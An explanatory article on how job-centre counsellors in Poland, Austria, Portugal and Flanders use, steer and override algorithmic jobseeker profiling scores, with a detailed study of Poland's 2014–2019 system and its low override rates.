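# How job-centre counsellors use and override profiling scores

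## How a profiling score reaches the counsellor

A public employment service is the state agency that registers unemployed people and helps them find jobs. In many countries it also checks who qualifies for unemployment benefit and pays it out. Its help ranges from passing on vacancies to active labour market programmes, which are publicly funded support such as training, wage subsidies and job-search coaching. Counsellors, called caseworkers in some of the studies, interview jobseekers and decide on their support.

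Some registered jobseekers will find work within weeks whatever the agency does, and sending them on a training course largely wastes money. Others are heading for long-term unemployment, defined as being involuntarily out of work for twelve months or more. In a study of Spanish employment offices, Junquera and Kern (2024) link long-term unemployment to lasting economic losses and poorer long-term health. Employment services therefore try to tell the two groups apart early. Profiling sorts jobseekers into groups by their estimated prospects of finding work, and the number or class each person receives is the profiling score.

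Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven (2019), in *Statistical profiling in public employment services*, a comparison for the OECD, distinguish three ways of profiling jobseekers: counsellors' judgement, rules and statistical models. In Germany, at the time they wrote, counsellors used their own judgement after an interview of about an hour. Until October 2018, the employment service of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, followed a rule that aimed to reach jobseekers under 25 within four months and everyone else within twelve. Because the rule reflected a political priority for the young, a 55-year-old waited longer than a young person with the same schooling, despite having worse prospects. The United States and Australia had statistical models running by 1998, and more European services adopted them after the financial crisis, when more people registered and budgets tightened.

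### Points and probabilities

Poland used a more elaborate set of rules from 2014 to 2019. A questionnaire of 24 questions gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points, with more points meaning lower employability. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces the origin of those points using internal ministry documents and interviews with twelve people involved in the algorithm or the legislation. Ministry officials and staff from eight local employment offices agreed the first scoring in discussion. A statistician then adjusted the formula until it divided the unemployed in proportions fixed beforehand, initially 60 per cent in the middle group and 20 per cent at either end, and later 70 and 15 per cent. Nobody estimated how likely anyone was to find work. Junquera and Kern observe that profiling rules often codify an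 institution's experience, and that services seldom test how well the rules predict.

A statistical model takes its weights from past cases. Austria's Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System, or AMAS, often called the AMS algorithm after the initials of the employment service, used logistic regression. Each characteristic $x_k$ is 1 if it applies to the jobseeker and 0 if it does not, each has a coefficient $b_k$ estimated from the records of earlier jobseekers, and the chance of finding work is

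$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) is based on technical and policy documents. One of these contains an illustrative model with a coefficient of −0.14 for being female, which multiplies the estimated odds of finding work by about 0.87. If a man's estimated chance were 67 per cent, that of a woman with an otherwise identical record would be about 64 per cent.

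A difference of three points can decide which group a jobseeker is placed in. AMAS calculated each person's chance of at least 90 days in unsubsidised work within seven months, and of at least 180 days within two years. It placed people above 66 per cent on the short-term measure in the high-prospects group, people below 25 per cent on the long-term measure in the low-prospects group, and everyone else in the middle group. The man in the example therefore has high prospects and the woman medium ones. A model like this still depends on human choices. For example, the Austrian service says it set the thresholds so that errors would be concentrated in the middle group, where jobseekers kept full support.

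A probability predicts a later event, so anyone with the records can check it. The developers of AMAS reported that 80 to 84 per cent of the people the model placed in the top group belonged there. Polish profiles contained no forecast, so no comparable check exists for them. A counsellor who thought a profile was wrong was disputing a rationing decision as much as an estimate.

Flanders and Portugal turned to machine learning. The Flemish model is a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. According to Desiere and colleagues, it uses hundreds of variables. Some come from "click data", the record of what a jobseeker does on the employment service's website, which is used as a proxy for motivation. The Portuguese model used XGBoost, a method that adds trees one at a time, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. Neither method produces a short table of weights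 that a counsellor could read.

### One jobseeker, three points of intervention

Ewa, an invented jobseeker, is 52 and registers at a Polish employment office in 2016 after the shop where she worked has closed. The software fills in eight answers on her questionnaire from existing records, including her age, sex and education. Her counsellor asks her the other sixteen questions and selects each answer from a fixed list. One question is about her main reason for registering. Ewa wants a job and also needs the public health insurance that comes with registration, but the form accepts only one reason. The counsellor's selection counts towards her score, so entering the answers is the first point at which a counsellor can intervene.

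After the last answer, the software adds up the points under two headings, distance from the labour market and readiness to enter or return to it. It multiplies the sums by coefficients and compares the result with fixed limits to propose a profile, such as profile III. The ministry kept the formula secret, so the jobseeker cannot find out which answer decided the profile. The counsellor can accept the proposal without comment, or choose another profile and justify the choice.

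These classes, the profiles of assistance, determined what support a person could receive. Profile II offered the widest range, including training and subsidised jobs, but jobseekers who neglected the duties attached to it could lose every entitlement. People in profile I could use job placement and, where a counsellor could justify it, some of the other services. In profile III, Ewa had no duty to look for work and no right to any regular programme, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur describe the special programmes meant for her group as hardly available. A counsellor could therefore do little for her at the third point of intervention, the support given after profiling. To send her on a course, a Polish counsellor had to intervene earlier, in the answers or the profile.

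In Austria, the service's own records and social insurance data would have supplied most of what the model needed. Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), a judgment of the country's highest administrative court, sets out the planned procedure as undisputed fact. The counsellor was to discuss the calculated chances with Ewa and settle on a strategy for her support. If she expressly saw her prospects differently, the counsellor was to record her view in the written agreement. The model left out motivation, debts, addiction and housing, so the counsellor was to weigh those.

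A Portuguese counsellor has to assess the risk of long-term unemployment when someone registers. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024), which reports the Portuguese field trial without naming the country, describes counsellors who saw the risk class the model assigned and either kept it or replaced it with their own. The choice of support came next. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) identifies the Portuguese employment service as the IEFP and mentions retraining, help with a CV and job-search training among the options. DSSG Fellowship's *Predicting long-term unemployment in Portugal* describes an IEFP model from before the trial that used the same three risk classes.

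In Flanders the score mainly affects how soon someone contacts Ewa. The strategy adopted in October 2018 was to screen all new jobseekers within six weeks, starting with those at highest risk. The Flemish model counts unemployment as long-term after six months, half the usual period. Ewa can still get counselling with a low risk score if a counsellor selects her or she asks for it. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found that the algorithm made the assignment for only a small fraction of the jobseekers studied.

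| System | Dates of use | Inputs | Output | What the class determines | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, profiles of assistance | 2014 to 2019 | 24 answers, 8 from records and 16 entered by the counsellor | Profile I, II or III | Which programmes are open and which duties apply | Counsellor, with a justification |
| Austria, AMAS | Test operation from November 2018; stopped in 2020 before national use | Age group, sex, nationality group, education, health, care duties, occupation, work history, region, length of the case | High, medium or low chances | Planned type and amount of support, with most for the middle group | Counsellor |
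| Portugal, risk classes | New model on trial October 2019 to June 2020; an earlier model had the same classes | Age, length of unemployment, profession, economic trends | Low, medium or high risk | Guides the counsellor's choice of support | Counsellor |
| Flanders, score of distance to work | From October 2018 | Hundreds of variables from records, counsellors' entries and website clicks | Estimated risk of more than six months' unemployment | Order in which the service contacts people | Score is advisory; counsellor decides on support |

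Allhutter and colleagues wrote when a national start in Austria in 2020 still seemed certain. The service later postponed the start to January 2021. The data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, and the service deleted the data that autumn, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*.

The same estimate can bring a jobseeker more help in one system and less in another. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) formalises the common arrangement, in which an office with limited places gives priority to the people with the highest predicted risk. Flanders does this when deciding whom to call first. Austria planned to concentrate spending on the middle group, on the grounds that expensive programmes did little for people with the best or worst prospects. However, *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation from the Austrian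 research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low predicted prospects than for those with medium ones. A counsellor who wants more help for someone has reason to raise the estimated risk under the Flemish approach and to move it towards the middle under the Austrian one.

### Discretion at the front desk

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of why such small decisions matter. He argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make public policy through the way they handle cases. General rules cannot settle every case, and there is never enough time or money for all of them. Frontline staff therefore ration what they have and develop routines and shortcuts, which become the policy their clients experience.

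Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that before Poland's 2014 reform, the groups with legal priority for support made up around 90 per cent of the unemployed, while in 2011 fewer than 13 in every 100 registered people received any programme. Because nearly everyone had priority, employment office staff decided who got support. The offices belonged to local government, so the ministry could not simply give staff orders, and it saw the profiling algorithm as a way to regain control over who got what. The algorithm moved some of the discretion from front-desk staff to the people who wrote the questions and set the limits.

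Discretion is a counsellor's freedom to decide a case on their own judgement. Formal discretion is what the rules allow, and counsellors in all four systems have plenty of it. It can affect whether a system is lawful. In September 2025, an Austrian court found AMAS compatible with data protection law because counsellors could override it (Eurofound, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR*, 2025). Practical discretion is what working conditions allow. A counsellor with ten minutes for an interview has less of it than one with forty, even under the same rule.

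An override is a counsellor's recorded change to the class the system proposed. If Ewa's counsellor moves her from profile III to profile II and gives a reason, that is an override. The counsellor could instead get the same result by changing the answer to the question about Ewa's reasons for registering and running the calculation again. This is a workaround, and it is indistinguishable from acceptance in the statistics.

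### What a low override rate can mean

Override rates are the easiest evidence to collect, and they are often low. Polish counsellors changed fewer than 4 per cent of profiles. Several different situations would produce such a low rate, so it does not by itself show that counsellors left the decision to the computer.

A low override rate may mean that counsellors looked at each case and agreed with the score, as the designers of a good model would hope. It could also result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, or from fear. *Time to Question if We Should*, a report by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues from a 2020 workshop of researchers, developers and officials, says that the Polish system recorded when staff overruled it, and discusses this as a way of monitoring and controlling counsellors. Counsellors who expect to answer for each change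 will probably make fewer. Time also matters, because counsellors have to explain changing a class but not accepting it. Allhutter and colleagues note that the plan in Austria was for counsellors to explain an override to the jobseeker too, and interviews there were already short. Counsellors who have adjusted the answers before the score is calculated also have little left to correct.

The override rate can greatly understate how often counsellors disagree with the software. Suppose counsellors in one office review 100 proposals, agree with 97 and change three. In a second office, counsellors also review 100 but disagree with 25. They fix 15 of those by re-entering answers, let seven stand because the waiting room is full, and formally change three. Both offices report an override rate of 3 per cent, although counsellors in the second disagreed with the software about eight times as often.

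To tell whether counsellors agree with a score or defer to it, researchers need to know what the counsellors would have said without it. In a pilot in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, which Desiere and colleagues describe, all the counsellors estimated how long a jobseeker would stay unemployed, but only half of them saw the model's result. Comparing the two halves can show how the result influenced the estimates. Sweden's employment service compared counsellors with its model only after introducing the model nationally, when it may already have influenced their judgement. The Swiss design would still miss workarounds, which researchers would need to find through interviews, observation, or a log of the answers that counsellors changed before accepting the result.

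## How counsellors and jobseekers shaped the answers behind the score

The fullest account of how answers got into a profiling system comes from Poland. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) draws on interviews with employment office staff and unemployed people. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"; Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) adds a 2019 survey of 190 offices, in which one randomly chosen member of the profiling staff answered for each office. Both studies rely on people's accounts of profiling interviews rather than recordings.

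### Sixteen questions and a hidden list

Jobseekers who refused to take part in profiling lost their status as unemployed, and the counsellor asking the questions could also strike them off the register for breaking the office's rules. Some did not realise they were being profiled. One jobseeker, who had to ask the researcher what the three profiles were, told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that the counsellor had simply started asking questions. The conversation often took place in an open-plan or shared office, although the regulations required privacy.

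The software took eight answers from existing records, and the counsellor ticked the other sixteen from a fixed list on the screen. The ministry advised counsellors to keep the questionnaire and the list out of the jobseeker's sight, so the jobseeker heard open questions without seeing the options the counsellor chose from.

One question was about what the person was able or ready to do to improve their chances of getting work. The listed answers included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, working part-time or in shifts, taking a job below one's qualifications, going abroad, starting a business, and not being ready to do anything. They also included taking a job without a contract, which few people would mention to an official unprompted. Someone who wasn't shown the list might have mentioned only one of these options, even if they would have agreed to half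 of them.

Counsellors dealt with this by explaining the questions. In the 2019 survey, 66 per cent of them said that jobseekers had difficulty answering some of the questions, and none said they never helped. 82 per cent reworded questions in at least half of their interviews, and 62 per cent changed the order that often. An experienced counsellor said the question about improving one's chances in particular needed so much explanation that "we need to steer" the conversation, by which she meant making the question clear. But if a counsellor explains it by mentioning commuting, the jobseeker is likely to talk about commuting, and would give a different answer to a colleague who mentioned shift work.

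This kind of help could change a jobseeker's score because of the scoring rules. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2020) examines the points attached to the answers. On the question about looking for work, a jobseeker had to name at least three of eleven activities, such as reading job adverts online, ringing employers or asking friends and family, to get no points, which was the best result. Suppose someone mentions only two. A counsellor who asks "Anything else? Friends, job fairs?" may well get a third, while one who reads the question aloud and waits will not. The two counsellors would enter different answers for the same person, though neither would have done anything improper.

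Conditional replies were harder to record. Some jobseekers said they would commute three hours a day, or move abroad, if the pay was good enough. The list of answers had no option for conditions, so the counsellor had to decide on the spot whether the person was ready or not. If she decided that a conditional reply did not count, and the jobseeker had offered nothing else, she had to choose "not ready to do anything", which scored 8 points, the most for any single answer. The designers did allow for conditions in another question, about choosing between a minimum-wage job and no job, where the answer "under certain conditions" scored only 1 point.

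Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how a counsellor who thought she already knew the answer to a question might enter it without asking, and was more tempted to do so when interviews lasted only a few minutes. For example, she might see that someone had registered repeatedly and turned down job offers, and conclude that the person was not motivated to work. But the person might have had good reasons for refusing, or their situation might have changed since. Refusals were also among the eight items the software took from the records, so the same refusal could count twice, once as a recorded fact and once through the counsellor's reading of it.

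Jobseekers could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, so they could not correct them. They also had no legal right to appeal against the resulting profile.

### A homeless jobseeker

Another question was about what made it difficult for the person to take up work. It had more than twenty possible answers, including lack of education or experience, health restrictions, caring for a child or another dependant, low pay on offer and too much competition. The answers did not include homelessness, a criminal record, a lack of connections or an unattractive appearance, although, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, jobseekers had raised all four unprompted and the ministry's pilot report had noted them. The designers also dropped the option "other", probably because the software could not have scored it.

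In the survey, 61 per cent of counsellors said that in at least half of their interviews they heard answers that were not on the lists. Counsellors had no uniform guidance for handling such answers, and they described three ways of dealing with a homeless jobseeker.

Homelessness was not on the list of difficulties, so one approach was to tick whatever seemed closest. One counsellor chose "too much competition" if she suspected that the only real problem was having no registered address, since employers did not want to hire people without one. If the problem was personal hygiene, she chose "lack of job search skills and self-presentation". Staff in another office looked for a listed difficulty that might be connected with homelessness, such as poor health or not being convinced of the need to work. The last approach was to decide that a homeless person was far from the labour market and make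 sure they ended up in profile III, whatever the software calculated.

Different counsellors could record the same fact as a feature of the labour market, a personal shortcoming, a health problem or an unwillingness to work. Not being convinced of the need to work scored the maximum of 8 points. A homeless person who wanted a job could be recorded as not wanting one because the counsellor was trying to find an entry that fitted.

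The counsellors who aimed straight for profile III had stopped using the questionnaire to reach a decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska do not specify whether they used an override or chose answers that would produce that profile. Either way, the jobseeker got health insurance with no duty to look for work, but had access to almost no programmes. That might suit someone too ill to work, but it would shut out someone who mainly needed an address and a subsidised job.

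Poland abolished profiling in June 2019, but the ministry kept the questionnaire as an optional aid for interviews. The answers no longer determined what support a person could receive. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* ("Profiling of assistance for the unemployed person"), reports that the revised questionnaire let counsellors type in answers as text, so they could now record that someone was homeless.

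### The values in the points

Many of the points reflected what officials thought an unemployed person should want. The 2020 paper by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska lists the points for many of the answers, including some that show this pattern.

| Question | Answers scoring 0 | Answers scoring more |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for registering | Job offers; training or an apprenticeship | Unemployment benefit 2; health insurance 4; support from social assistance 5; pre-retirement benefit 8 |
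| Would you register if you already had health insurance? | Yes | No 4 |
| Do you expect to find work on your own soon? | Good chance; some chance with the office's support | No chance, the office should find me work 7 |
| What makes you want to work, apart from the income? | Keeping active; personal and professional development | Providing for myself or my family 1; a pension 2; nothing except the income 2; other people expect it 6; nothing at all 8 |
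| A minimum-wage job or no job? | The job | The job under certain conditions 1; no job 7 |

The jobseeker with the best score wanted help finding work and no money from the state. They looked for jobs on their own initiative, would accept the minimum wage without conditions, and wanted to work to stay active or develop themselves. Needing to feed a family scored slightly worse as a motive. Women received a point for their sex, so the person with the best background score was a man. He was healthy, highly educated and aged 25 to 39, lived in a large town or city, and had been out of work for less than six months.

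Some of the scoring is reasonable, since people with little schooling, or who have been out of work for two years, probably do find it harder to get a job. It is much less clear that someone who works to support a family is harder to place than someone who works to keep active, and the designers never checked whether the answers predicted who found work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also object that the points turned problems such as poor rural transport and discrimination against women into deficiencies of the individual. Parliament voted on the three profiles but not on any of these points. In a later study of the system, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur concluded that the differences between the law and the algorithm reflected political decisions.

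Small choices in recording answers could therefore change a jobseeker's profile. The 2020 paper gives the limits as simple totals, without the coefficients. More than 22 of a possible 155 points led to profile II, and more than 59 led to profile III. Suppose that Ewa, the invented shop worker who wants a job and also needs health insurance, has 57 points from her other answers. Her counsellor could truthfully record either as her main reason for registering. If the counsellor records job offers, Ewa stays at 57 and gets profile II, with access to training and subsidised work. If the counsellor records health insurance, Ewa has 61 and gets profile III.

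Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues make a related statistical criticism. The designers defended the questionnaire with a method from psychological testing, in which the observed score is the sum of a true value and an error, $Z = T + E$. Because of the error, two people whose scores differ by a few points may have the same true value. But the Polish system sorted people as though $E$ were zero, even though the score depended on how a counsellor had phrased a question and which of the listed answers seemed closest.

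### Who coached whom

Everything described so far could happen without anyone trying to obtain a particular profile, but some people had reasons to try. Profile III carried no duty to look for work, so it suited people who had registered only for the health insurance and those whom staff suspected of preferring undeclared work. Profile II suited anyone who wanted training or a subsidised job.

A jobseeker who wanted profile III could get most of the necessary points by choosing their answers. The 2020 paper lists points for nine statements about attitudes or job search, most of which an office would have had trouble disproving. They include not knowing when one could start work, being ready to do nothing to improve one's chances, preferring no job to the minimum wage, and having prepared no application in the past month. With health insurance as the reason for registering, the nine add up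 to 58 points. Being 50 or over added another 5, enough to cross the limit of 59.

*Dziennik Internautów*, an online magazine, published the leaked questionnaire and the ministry's handbook for staff in 2014. The ministry withheld the scoring until Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights foundation, won a court case over it in April 2016. Even without the scoring, jobseekers could easily guess how an answer such as "nothing makes me want to work" would count.

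Flaszyńska writes that the questionnaire began to circulate online and that people who wanted to avoid the office's attention often chose their answers to get profile III. She adds that more resourceful jobseekers got into profile II by tailoring their answers, which gave them quick access to many kinds of help. She offers no figures for either group. In January 2020 she asked all 340 offices how they now recognised people far from the labour market, and 317 replied. In one reply she quotes, an office volunteered that some people had used profile III to avoid job offers and programmes. This is an office's view of jobseekers' motives, about which staff had firm opinions. Some of the staff Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed believed that most people in profile III had registered only for the insurance.

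The answers don't show whether jobseekers were being honest or strategic. Flaszyńska reports that 41 per cent of the people who registered in the first half of 2019 gave health insurance as their main reason. An honest person who needed insurance and a strategic one who wanted profile III would both have given that answer. If many jobseekers had been tailoring their answers to get profile II, fewer would probably have given one that carried a 4-point penalty, but this is weak evidence because many people knew nothing about the points.

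The other main source is Panoptykon's October 2015 report. Jędrzej Niklas, one of its three authors, drew on it for *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article on the website of HIIG, a Berlin research institute. The article states that unemployed people tried to game the system "in various different ways" but doesn't describe any of them. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) repeats the point and cites the 2015 report for it, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. The report's main concerns, according to Panoptykon (2016), were discrimination and the lack of transparency. None of these accounts describes a particular jobseeker who learned the answers and received the profile they wanted. The incentives and the leak make it very likely that this happened, but nobody has shown how often.

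### Counsellors who steered

There is better evidence that counsellors steered the result, because some of them described doing it. The staff who made sure that homeless people ended up in profile III had chosen the profile before the software proposed one. The HIIG article also describes strategies that researchers found among staff, which included fitting the profile to the jobseeker's expectations, treating the computer's result as final, and using it as one part of a broader assessment. GISWatch cites a 2019 parliamentary document for the first of these. Neither source makes clear whether counsellors fitted the profile by choosing answers, which would be a workaround, or by changing the profile afterwards.

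A counsellor and a jobseeker could also want the same thing without ever discussing it. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that profile III was "a big plus" for her, because she did not have to look after the people in it and had more time for those she could help. If a jobseeker only wants health insurance, both are better off when the counsellor records ambiguous answers as a lack of interest in work. There is no direct evidence that counsellors recorded answers this way for this reason, but it would be very hard to detect, since the jobseeker would have no reason to complain and there would be no override for the counsellor to explain.

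In training, staff learned to look for dishonesty in jobseekers. The ministry's 2014 handbook, issued when profiling began, presented the unemployed as likely to make false declarations to get services they were not entitled to. This was the official reason for hiding the list of answers. Counsellors also learned that they could change a profile if a person's attitude seemed not to match their answers. The pilot report did give some grounds for caution, noting signs that jobseekers gave the answers they thought the office wanted to hear. People commonly do this in compulsory interviews with someone who has power over them, and it falls well short of planning to cheat.

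Hiding the list of options also gave little protection once the questionnaire had leaked, because anyone determined to mislead the office could look them up beforehand. Those who still came unprepared were mostly people who had not thought of gaming the questions, and they might forget to mention a third way of looking for work.

In a 2019 report summarised by Flaszyńska, Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that in most of the employment offices it inspected, jobseekers had trouble understanding some questions and there were doubts about how to interpret the suggested answers. The auditors warned that this made it harder to establish a person's real situation and could lead to the wrong profile. The ministry's 2016 survey of 327 offices is less relevant because the results Flaszyńska gives are about whether profiling was useful. In that survey, 45 per cent of the offices said it did not help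 them direct support better. On this evidence, misunderstanding probably distorted more Polish profiles than deliberate coaching did.

### What jobseekers want recorded

While officials worried that jobseekers would misrepresent themselves, jobseekers worry that the system will describe them inaccurately. *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* (Scott, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports on a workshop held in Berlin in October 2021 with 13 unemployed migrants, most of them refugees. The participants reviewed a translated version of the Dutch Work Profiler, which uses an online questionnaire to estimate a person's chance of finding work within twelve months. The workshop did not directly concern the Polish system, and all the participants spoke fairly good German, so people with greater language difficulties were missing.

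Several of their complaints would still have been familiar in a Polish employment office. One participant said that official websites sometimes contained questions "that you cannot answer". Another thought many people would struggle with the German in a questionnaire like the Dutch one. A third argued that a computer could not judge personality, which matters in service jobs. One person said that time with a counsellor was too short to give an accurate picture, and that a week of coaching had worked much better. Most of the group did not object to profiling as long as it gave them guidance and was not used to deny them support.

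Jobseekers disagreed about who should enter the answers. Some found the questions simple enough to answer alone and liked being able to do so online. Others preferred to talk to someone, because a conversation could better account for circumstances such as childcare. One participant welcomed the online form but also wanted to meet a counsellor. In Poland, jobseekers met a counsellor, but only the counsellor saw the form.

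## How often Polish counsellors changed the result, and why so rarely

Polish jobseekers could not appeal against their profile, so a wrong result stood unless the counsellor changed it. The country's ombudsman criticised the lack of an appeal. The regulation that governed profiling, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2014) ("Regulation on profiling assistance for the unemployed person"), required the employment office to analyse each person's situation and chances when it set the profile. But in practice, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, the system worked almost like automatic decision-making in its first months.

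### What it took to change a profile

To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification into the software, which displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that the counsellor "should remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018) give this procedure as one reason why counsellors seldom changed profiles. Writing a justification took time, and the ministry could inspect every change.

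The handbook advised counsellors to change a profile when a jobseeker's attitude seemed to contradict their answers. That advice suits someone who gives all the right answers but seems to have no interest in a job. It helps much less with Ewa, the invented shop worker who was placed in profile III because the form accepted only one reason for registering, since her answers were true and her attitude matched them. Her counsellor would be objecting to the points attached to health insurance, and would have to explain that in a justification the ministry might read.

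The ministry knew from its own 2014 analysis that staff avoided changing results. That November, it wrote to office directors announcing measures to encourage counsellors to correct results they thought wrong, including a list of standard justifications. Picking a reason from a list is quicker than writing one, but the software still recorded the change.

### One change in about 170

Counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, or about one in 170. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues take this figure from a ministry report on the reasons for profile changes in the first half-year of profiling. The system started on 27 May 2014, and during this start-up period offices had to profile everyone already on their registers as well as new arrivals.

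According to the same report, 51.7 per cent of the staff who carried out profiling never changed a profile, and in 32 per cent of the offices nobody did. The 2018 article by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, citing a 2015 letter from the ministry to office directors, says that 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. The 51.7 and 49.3 per cent add up to 101, so one figure may be wrong, or they may cover slightly different periods. Either way, about half of the counsellors had changed a profile, but they did so very rarely.

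Much less is known about later years. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think counsellors probably made corrections more often over time, but they give no later rate. The ministry wrote three more evaluations, using data from 2015 and the first three quarters of 2016. If the rate rose to nearly 4 per cent, counsellors would still have accepted about 24 of every 25 proposals.

The 0.58 per cent also combines changes in opposite directions. Counsellors may mostly have moved people from profile III to profile II to get them help, or from II to III to exclude those they considered unwilling. The handbook's advice about attitudes could justify either, but its general suspicion of jobseekers suggests the second is more likely.

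Overrides in either direction had almost no effect on the national distribution of profiles. According to ministry data for the end of each year from 2015 to 2019, about 2 per cent of the unemployed were in profile I, 63 to 68 per cent in profile II and 29 to 35 per cent in profile III. Profile III was at least 14 percentage points above the designers' last target of 15 per cent. Overrides at the 2014 rate could have added less than one point. The rest of the gap must have come from the scoring, the answers counsellors entered or the people on the register. Flaszyńska attributes the shift to the economic recovery, in which the people easiest to place found work and left the register.

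### Who made the changes

A simple calculation gives some idea of whether a few counsellors made most of the changes. Suppose every profile had the same 0.58 per cent chance of being changed, whoever the counsellor was. A counsellor who profiled $n$ people would then make at least one change with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.0058)^n$$

This reaches 49 per cent when $n$ is about 117. If each counsellor had profiled about 117 people, the ministry's figures would match what chance would produce if all counsellors were equally inclined to object.

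Most counsellors probably profiled more people than that, since ministry data for 2014 show an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If each counsellor had completed 234 profiles and changes were spread by chance, 74 per cent of counsellors would have made at least one change. Only about 49 per cent did, so the changes were more concentrated than chance would explain. Even so, the average would have been only 1.4 changes per counsellor, or about 2.8 among those who made any.

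However, 234 is the average number of people registered per counsellor, which may be quite different from the number each one profiled in the first half-year. The average also hides differences between counsellors. A counsellor who mainly did other work and profiled 30 people would probably have made no changes, even if they were as willing to object as anyone else. The table compares some possibilities, using invented figures for the unequal workloads. Its rows about offices assume that offices without changes employed 32 per cent of counsellors.

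| Assumption | Counsellors with at least one change |
|---|---|
| Everyone profiles 234 people, with the same chance of a change | 74% |
| Half profile 434 people and half profile 34, with the same chance of a change | 55% |
| Everyone profiles 234 people, but 32% of offices make no changes | 59% |
| Unequal workloads, and 32% of offices make no changes | 42% |
| Ministry's figures | 48 to 49% |

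Unequal workloads and differences between offices could together produce a greater concentration of overrides than the ministry recorded. We therefore need not assume that a few determined counsellors kept overriding the software while their colleagues accepted its results. Such counsellors may well have existed, but they cannot be identified from these figures.

The evidence for differences between offices is much stronger. If every profile had the same 0.58 per cent chance of being changed, a small office with five counsellors who each profiled 234 people would make about seven changes, and the chance of it making none would be about 1 in 900. Yet almost a third of all offices made none. Chance could explain this only if those offices had profiled fewer than 200 people each. Something about the offices themselves must have mattered, such as instructions from managers, a shared habit or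 how staff had learned to use the software.

### Critics who accepted the result

In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) use interviews, documents and statistics to examine why frontline staff criticised the algorithm but were reluctant to overrule it. They conclude that this reluctance depended on context, including policy and how offices were organised, and that some counsellors worked around the system without openly correcting it. The policy factors they discuss are ambiguous rules and electronic surveillance. The office factors are working conditions and managers, who passed the ministry's policy on to staff. They also discuss how individual counsellors differed in taking responsibility for the decision.

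Research on automated decisions usually attributes rare overrides to automation bias. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* (*Journal of European Social Policy*) that this research has neglected the circumstances in which frontline staff supervise a system. Using several kinds of evidence from the Polish employment offices, she finds that four types of factor shaped how staff did this, namely policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The other Polish sources contain examples that fit each type.

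The ministry gave counsellors conflicting messages. It justified profiling as a way to limit the "error of subjectivisation" that it thought likely when staff decided without a mathematical tool who should get which programme. In the same handbook, it told staff that they could overrule the tool when they sensed something was wrong. A counsellor who took the ministry's argument seriously would have doubted the judgement she needed for an override. The law was little help, because it named the three profiles without defining who belonged in them. A counsellor who moved Ewa to profile II therefore had only her own opinion of Ewa to put in the justification, with no rule to point to as there was when she rejected an application for lack of documents.

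Counsellors had financial reasons to leave people in profile III. The 2014 reform rewarded offices for the share of people who found work after taking part in a programme, and the offices could pass the money on to staff as bonuses. Flaszyńska writes that employees on low wages often thought of the bonus as a fourteenth month's pay. One senior manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that, since the office could not help everyone, "you have to pick raisins and invest in them". The manager advised staff to give training to motivated people in profile I, which the law allowed in justified cases without an override.

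Helping someone in profile III usually did require an override, and the office had less to gain from it. Suppose Ewa's counsellor moves her from profile III to profile II. She becomes eligible for a course, but she may not get a place because there are too few. If she takes a course and does not find a job afterwards, the office's results suffer. The change would also mean more appointments, since counsellors in one office saw people in profile II as often as once a week and those in profile III as rarely as twice a year. A counsellor could therefore be quite sure that Ewa belonged in profile II and still decide that the override was not worth making.

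Professionalism concerns how counsellors understood their own role. In the ministry's spring 2016 survey, 54 per cent of offices said the system was too inflexible and that the limits on help for each profile sometimes stopped them from acting effectively. Flaszyńska finds this complaint revealing because counsellors assigned the profiles themselves and could change them as a person's situation became clearer. She thinks the training did too little to explain that the tool should assist staff, not replace them, and that many treated profiling as a bureaucratic duty. She also says offices had not prepared staff for difficult interviews, so staff concentrated on getting through the questions.

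Her criticism is partly fair, since the offices had a remedy and hardly used it. But she also observes that individual counsellors had limited independence to make decisions. The ministry had presented their judgement as a source of error and reminded them on screen that it was recording their changes. Understandably, many of them regarded the profile as the ministry's decision.

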